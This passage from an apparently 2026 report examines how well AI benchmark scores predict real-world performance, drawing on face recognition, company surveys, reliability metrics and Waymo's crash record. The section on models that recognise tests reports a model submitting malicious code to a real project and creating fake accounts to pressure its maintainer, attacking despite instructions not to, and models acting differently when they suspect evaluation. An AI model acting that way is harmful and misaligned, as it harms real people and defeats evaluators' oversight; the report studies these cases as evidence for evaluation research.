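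The search for software flaws allows a more direct comparison between a test and use. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 of these and 18 real ones. A score based only on the planted flaws would have left out the real ones, which were the most useful part of the work.

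Successes like these are weak evidence of how often a model fails, since people rarely publish unsuccessful attempts. They also don't carry over to work where results can't be checked quickly. A security team can run an attack to see whether it works, but a designer can't expect a client to review 200 bathroom designs.

### Models that recognise a test

A face recognition algorithm scores two photos the same way at NIST as at an airport, but a frontier model might behave differently in a test because it can often detect that it is in one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It measured how often a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from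 each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the company's older ones.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model notices a test unprompted or acts differently when it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has looked for both since an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

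Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident without internet access. They edited the notes the model was working from to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person. The more evidence they included, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces. After they added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. An examiner who only asked questions would have judged the model much safer than it was.

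The institute also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in at most 1%. These rates can't be compared directly with the nine runs out of 43, because each simulated run started from a record of failed attempts at the exercise.

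The low rates for the newer Anthropic models seem to come from better training, but those models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

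The 32% figure may be too high for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated, and it might be more careful with targets it took to be real.

Other studies differ on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which had models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obvious hazard looks more like a test and is also easier to refuse. In one run, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, then decided that passing the test probably meant going ahead, and did so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning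 models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### Company profits

Most companies that use AI still report no effect on profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people from May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, and 44% of those organisations were using it at scale, up from 38% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

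Models improved greatly between the two surveys, so better models were not enough to raise that share within a year. The measure is crude, because a company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same in both years. But the share of respondents who reported a significant impact and credited AI with at least 5% of profit also stayed flat, at about 6%.

Some of the survey's results suggest slow adoption. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40%, but it stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Both groups could buy the same models, so the difference must come from the organisations or the kind of work they do. About a fifth of respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI. ITPro reports that the consulting firm Accenture also found that companies were adopting AI faster than they changed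 their procedures.

Low capability probably matters too, since the best model still fails on five out of six freelance projects. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare companies that do the same work with the same model but organise that work differently. The McKinsey survey can't separate them because it doesn't record which models people used or how well the models did each task.

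Individual workers were much more positive, and 80% of those who used AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive. METR's first trial is a reason for caution about these answers, because its developers felt faster while working more slowly. But 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. This is a change in what companies do, even if most have not yet seen the effect in their profits.

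Managers have overestimated how often AI would lead to job cuts. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% in 2026 reported a reduction. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected a reduction in the coming year. If they have overestimated by the same proportion as the 2025 respondents, about 17% will report a reduction in 2027.

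## The inference from a benchmark curve to deployment, premise by premise

A manager who expects better benchmark scores to change a business within a year is relying on several assumptions at once. Written out, the argument from a rising curve to results in use has five premises:

1. The trend in scores will continue.
2. The score tracks the ability in its name.
3. Test conditions resemble conditions of use.
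4. Rare errors, and errors that affect particular groups, shrink along with the average.
5. The people and institutions around the system can use the gain.

A forecast of results in deployment depends on all five premises, unlike a forecast of next year's score, which depends only on the one about the trend. If each premise were 80% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be about 33%. A premise can fail slightly or in the user's favour, so it helps to consider how far each failure would move the forecast and in which direction.

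### Will the trend continue?

Face recognition errors fell far faster after 2013 than the earlier trend implied, kept falling at roughly the new pace until 2021, and then fell more slowly on several kinds of photo.

That history may be a poor guide to frontier models, because a face matcher can't help build the next face matcher, while frontier models write code and run experiments for their developers. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a forecast based on past growth rates will be too low and will fall further behind each year. For example, if the pace doubled, an ability that had been growing tenfold a year would grow a hundredfold a year.

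But faster research only helps where research was the bottleneck. Developers also need chips, and writing code faster doesn't shorten a training run that takes weeks. The recent trend should already include any speed-up so far. The public evidence for a further speed-up is mixed, because METR found one inside Anthropic that the best public scores don't show. A reasonable forecaster would extend the current pace and leave more room for error above the central estimate than below it.

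### Does the score track the ability?

NIST's main score fits this premise well because it directly counts the genuine matches that the software misses. A face matcher does one task, so it is fairly clear what the score measures. A frontier model does thousands of tasks, and a "reasoning" benchmark is a set of questions its designers thought would require reasoning, so it is less clear what that score measures.

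Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether such labels are meaningful. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 covering four kinds of capability and 39 covering seven kinds of safety, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If the labels are meaningful, the rankings from two reasoning benchmarks should be more similar to each other than either is to the ranking from a knowledge benchmark.

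Capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as strongly as those with the same label, but safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies report for new commercial models, so a better bias score may simply mean that the model reasons better.

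The overlap between capability benchmarks helps forecasters somewhat, because a model that improves on one will probably improve on others. However, the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Large models beat small ones at nearly everything, so scores on any two capability tests will correlate across such a wide range of sizes. The correlation may be much weaker among the few leading models an employer would choose between. For example, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering.

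The variety of tasks therefore doesn't clearly raise or lower a capability forecast, but it makes the forecast range wider for any single job than for an overall index. For safety, a rising score on one benchmark is weak evidence that scores on another will rise, even if both have the same name.

Another difference is that NIST hides most of its photos, whereas most language model benchmarks are public. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts public access as an advantage because anyone can reproduce the results. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a high score indicates wider ability only if developers didn't train the model on the benchmark's data and the model learned the concepts behind the questions. Outsiders often can't check the training data.

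A model that could solve 70% of the questions on a public test without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, will score about 76% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70%). If every later model has memorised the same fifth, the scores will be too high but will rise more slowly than true ability. If each model has memorised more than the last, the scores will rise faster than true ability. Forecasts of performance in use should therefore be adjusted down when the test questions are public, but the rate of improvement may need adjusting in either direction.

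The correction should vary by benchmark. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-5.4 Pro did no worse overall on the hidden problems than on those OpenAI had seen. A forecaster might subtract several points from an old public test and nothing from a new hidden one.

### Do test conditions resemble use?

Face recognition often did much worse in use than in tests. Two studies of the same software for Essex Police gave very different hit rates.

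A language model can cope with bad conditions in more ways than face matching software can, which raises the forecast of how well it will perform in deployment. Face matching software can only score a dark picture or reject it, but a model can ask for a better one, follow a written rule about unusual cases, look something up or try again. Its user can also give it more computation than the tester did, which raises the forecast further. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of hacking tests in which scores kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, up to 50 million. If a score rose by five points for every tenfold increase in tokens, a test that stopped at one million would understate performance at 50 million by about 8.5 points.

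The same flexibility lets small changes cause failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". An agent may also fail because a database returns its columns in a different order. The way a person reaches the model may matter too, as the title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states. Programs, including most test software, use a model through a connection called an API. Unlike a face matcher, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently outside the test.

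Whether to raise or lower the forecast depends mostly on who controls the setting. A company that can rewrite its instructions, pay for many attempts and check the results may do better than the benchmark suggests. A member of the public who tells a chatbot only half the relevant symptoms will probably do worse.

### Do rare errors shrink with the average?

As face recognition improved, missed matches became rare for nearly everyone, but large gaps in false matches between groups remained in many products.

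A language model's weaknesses may be easier to repair than a face matcher's, but a company has to discover them first. A company that learns its agent mishandles refunds for deceased customers can add an instruction that afternoon, while a police force can't use an instruction to reduce its face matcher's errors on elderly women. NIST knew which groups to compare when it tested face matchers, but nobody has a complete list of the kinds of task on which an agent might fail.

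Reliability has also improved more slowly than average scores. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially, but their overall measure of reliability barely improved, and the leading companies had similar results. One part of that measure is whether an agent gets the same outcome each time it repeats a task. If p is its success rate on a task over several runs, then

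consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a consistency of 0.64. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1. Both are 90% accurate, but a user of the second agent can learn which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues leave harmful actions out of the overall score because an average would hide them. To score those actions separately, they multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the harm is, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that causes a catastrophe in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99 on that scale. The study came out in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

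### The test case of driverless cars

Driverless cars have a longer public record of rare errors than AI agents do. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

The average seems to be real. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports from the companies, but decided for themselves which incidents a human driver would have reported to the police.

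The reductions varied by type of crash. The table shows Waymo's estimate of how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
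| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes were nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but would have been about 17% of the human drivers'. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in some of these a person may have driven into the back of a Waymo, which better software could do little to prevent. Results also varied by city. The institute found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

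None of Waymo's comparisons cover freeways, because its cars have driven too few miles on them. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

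Waymo resumed the service later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

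These failures are consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo says they caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have counted as injury crashes even if the comparison had included freeways. For the same reason, a forecaster who watched only the injury rate would have had no warning of the ban.

Repairs didn't reliably remove the rare errors either. California's regulator said the Route 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Federal investigators are also examining Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after Waymo said it had installed a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

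The errors may still have been becoming less frequent, since a growing fleet can have more incidents even while its rate per mile falls. The published counts don't include how many closures the cars handled correctly or how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

Even Waymo's mileage is too small to measure the rarest events. The company doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it couldn't yet detect a difference between its vehicles and human drivers. If a type of failure never occurred in 271.3 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as about one per 90 million miles (the upper end of a 95% range).

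The premise therefore held for the common kinds of injury crash, though to very different degrees, and did not rule out failures that the average left out. For frontier models, a forecast of rare, serious errors should likewise be more pessimistic than the average score suggests. It should also be much less certain, because most companies that use agents have far less data on their performance than Waymo has from its miles and crashes.

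### Can people and institutions use the gain?

British police kept the original face search algorithm on their national database for about seven years, while the best software improved greatly. Some investigators treated the old algorithm's matches as proof.

Frontier models should spread faster than face recognition did because they are easier to deliver, so the forecast should be higher than that history alone suggests. A police force has to convert millions of photos when it changes its face matcher, but a company that rents a language model over the internet can often switch to a new version in a day. Software updates can also reach a fleet of cars quickly. One of Waymo's November recalls concerned cars that responded badly to police directing traffic by hand, and the company had finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

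However, getting permission takes longer than delivery. California wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back on freeways, and Potter reports that it has given no timetable. A handful of incidents without injuries stopped all of Waymo's freeway rides, even though the great majority had gone well. An office that uses an AI agent could face a similar all-or-nothing decision after one bad mistake. A new model may also behave differently from the old one, so a careful customer has to test it before relying on it.

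*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that benchmark success is often a weak proxy for the human outcomes organisations want. One mistake it describes is treating good performance with AI help as a lasting improvement in people's abilities. For example, a student who writes better essays with a chatbot may write no better without it. This matters to a school but hardly at all to a firm that only wants the essays, so how far to lower the forecast depends on the user's goal.

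### What one technology can teach about another

Face recognition is enough to refute the claim that better average accuracy always closes gaps between groups. But it is only one case, so it can't show how often those gaps remain as accuracy improves.

To support borrowing from other fields, Rabanser and colleagues reviewed how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control judge reliability. Four concerns recurred despite large differences in technology: whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances, fails predictably and limits the harm when it fails. A concern shared by four industries is less likely to reflect the peculiarities of any one of them. Waymo notes that road safety researchers also commonly pool evidence across several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking, which gives them more data but hides differences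 between products.

On the other side of the argument, Waymo also advises against comparing its cars with the national average crash rate, because crash rates vary so much from place to place. If Ohio's crash rate is a poor guide to San Francisco's, the time it takes for mugshot errors to halve is probably a worse guide to progress in software agents. *Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026), a summary of a conference session where Grother spoke, concluded that accuracy testing for faces is mature but that "new problems need new benchmarks".

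Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different things. The questions that came up in face recognition about thresholds, labels, hard inputs and old software apply well to other systems, but a forecaster has to find new numbers for each use.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a licensing office wants an AI agent to check the documents people send with their applications and flag any that are forged or altered. All the numbers in this example, including the multipliers, are illustrative.

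A benchmark for this task measures the share of faulty documents an agent flags, at a setting where it also wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The best agent today scores 90%, so it misses 10%. Two of those ten percentage points are an error floor, caused by good documents that the benchmark wrongly lists as faulty. The true miss rate is therefore about 8%. The forecaster expects it to halve every 12 months, but thinks the halving time H could be anywhere from 8 to 24 months. In two years,

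true miss rate = 8% × (1/2)^(24/H)

This gives 2%, with a range of 1% to 4%. Adding back the two points for wrong labels gives a forecast score of 96%, with a range of 94% to 97%. Someone who saw only that score would expect the office to miss about 4% of faulty documents.

| Illustrative miss rate in two years | H = 8 months | H = 12 months | H = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the benchmark reports it | 3% | 4% | 6% |
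| Without wrong labels | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| At a stricter threshold (× 2) | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| With some phone photos (× 1.4) | 2.8% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| For the worst-served group (× 1.5) | 4.2% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| With software that is a year old | 11.9% | 16.8% | 23.8% |

The threshold has to change because the staff can review only about 500 false alarms a month. The office receives 100,000 documents a month, of which 99,000 are good, and at the benchmark's setting the agent would wrongly flag 4,950 of the good ones. The staff therefore need a setting that flags 0.5% of good documents. The example assumes that this change doubles the misses.

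The benchmark uses clean scans, but a fifth of the office's documents arrive as phone photos, on which the agent misses faults three times as often. The overall miss rate is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 times the rate on scans. The agent does worst for people whose documents come from countries that are rare in the training data, missing their faulty documents at 1.5 times the average rate.

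Finally, the office takes a year to test and approve each new version, so in two years it will be using the best agent available one year from now. This doubles the central estimate, to 16.8% for the worst-served group and 11.2% for all applicants. The delay also makes the forecast more certain. The highest figure in the last row is twice the lowest, compared with four times in the row above, because the software the office will be using is one year away instead of two.

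The range reflects uncertainty only about the pace of progress, but the multipliers could be wrong too. If the stricter threshold quadrupled the misses instead of doubling them, the central estimate for the worst-served group would be about 34%. A factor of four is not extreme, since in face recognition the best miss rate in the repeated 2013 test was about seven times as high at a strict threshold as for top-rank searches.

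The office could lower the estimate by instructing the agent to ask for a proper scan whenever a photo is poor. If half the people who sent photos then sent a scan, the photo multiplier would fall from 1.4 to 1.2, and the central estimate for the worst-served group from 16.8% to 14.4%.

A new method could also break the trend, as one did in face recognition after 2013. Suppose the true miss rate in two years were a tenth of the central forecast, or 0.2%. The benchmark score would be 97.8% instead of 96%, which would look like a small difference. But an office with up-to-date software would miss 0.8% of faulty documents from the worst-served group instead of 8.4%.

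The office can measure most of these numbers instead of guessing them. It could run today's agent, at the threshold it plans to use, on 300 documents it knows to be faulty, all from the worst-served group and with the usual mix of scans and photos. If the multipliers in the table are right, the agent would miss about 34% of them, and the trial would measure that rate to within about five percentage points. The office would then have to forecast only how fast the software will improve and how long its own approval will take.
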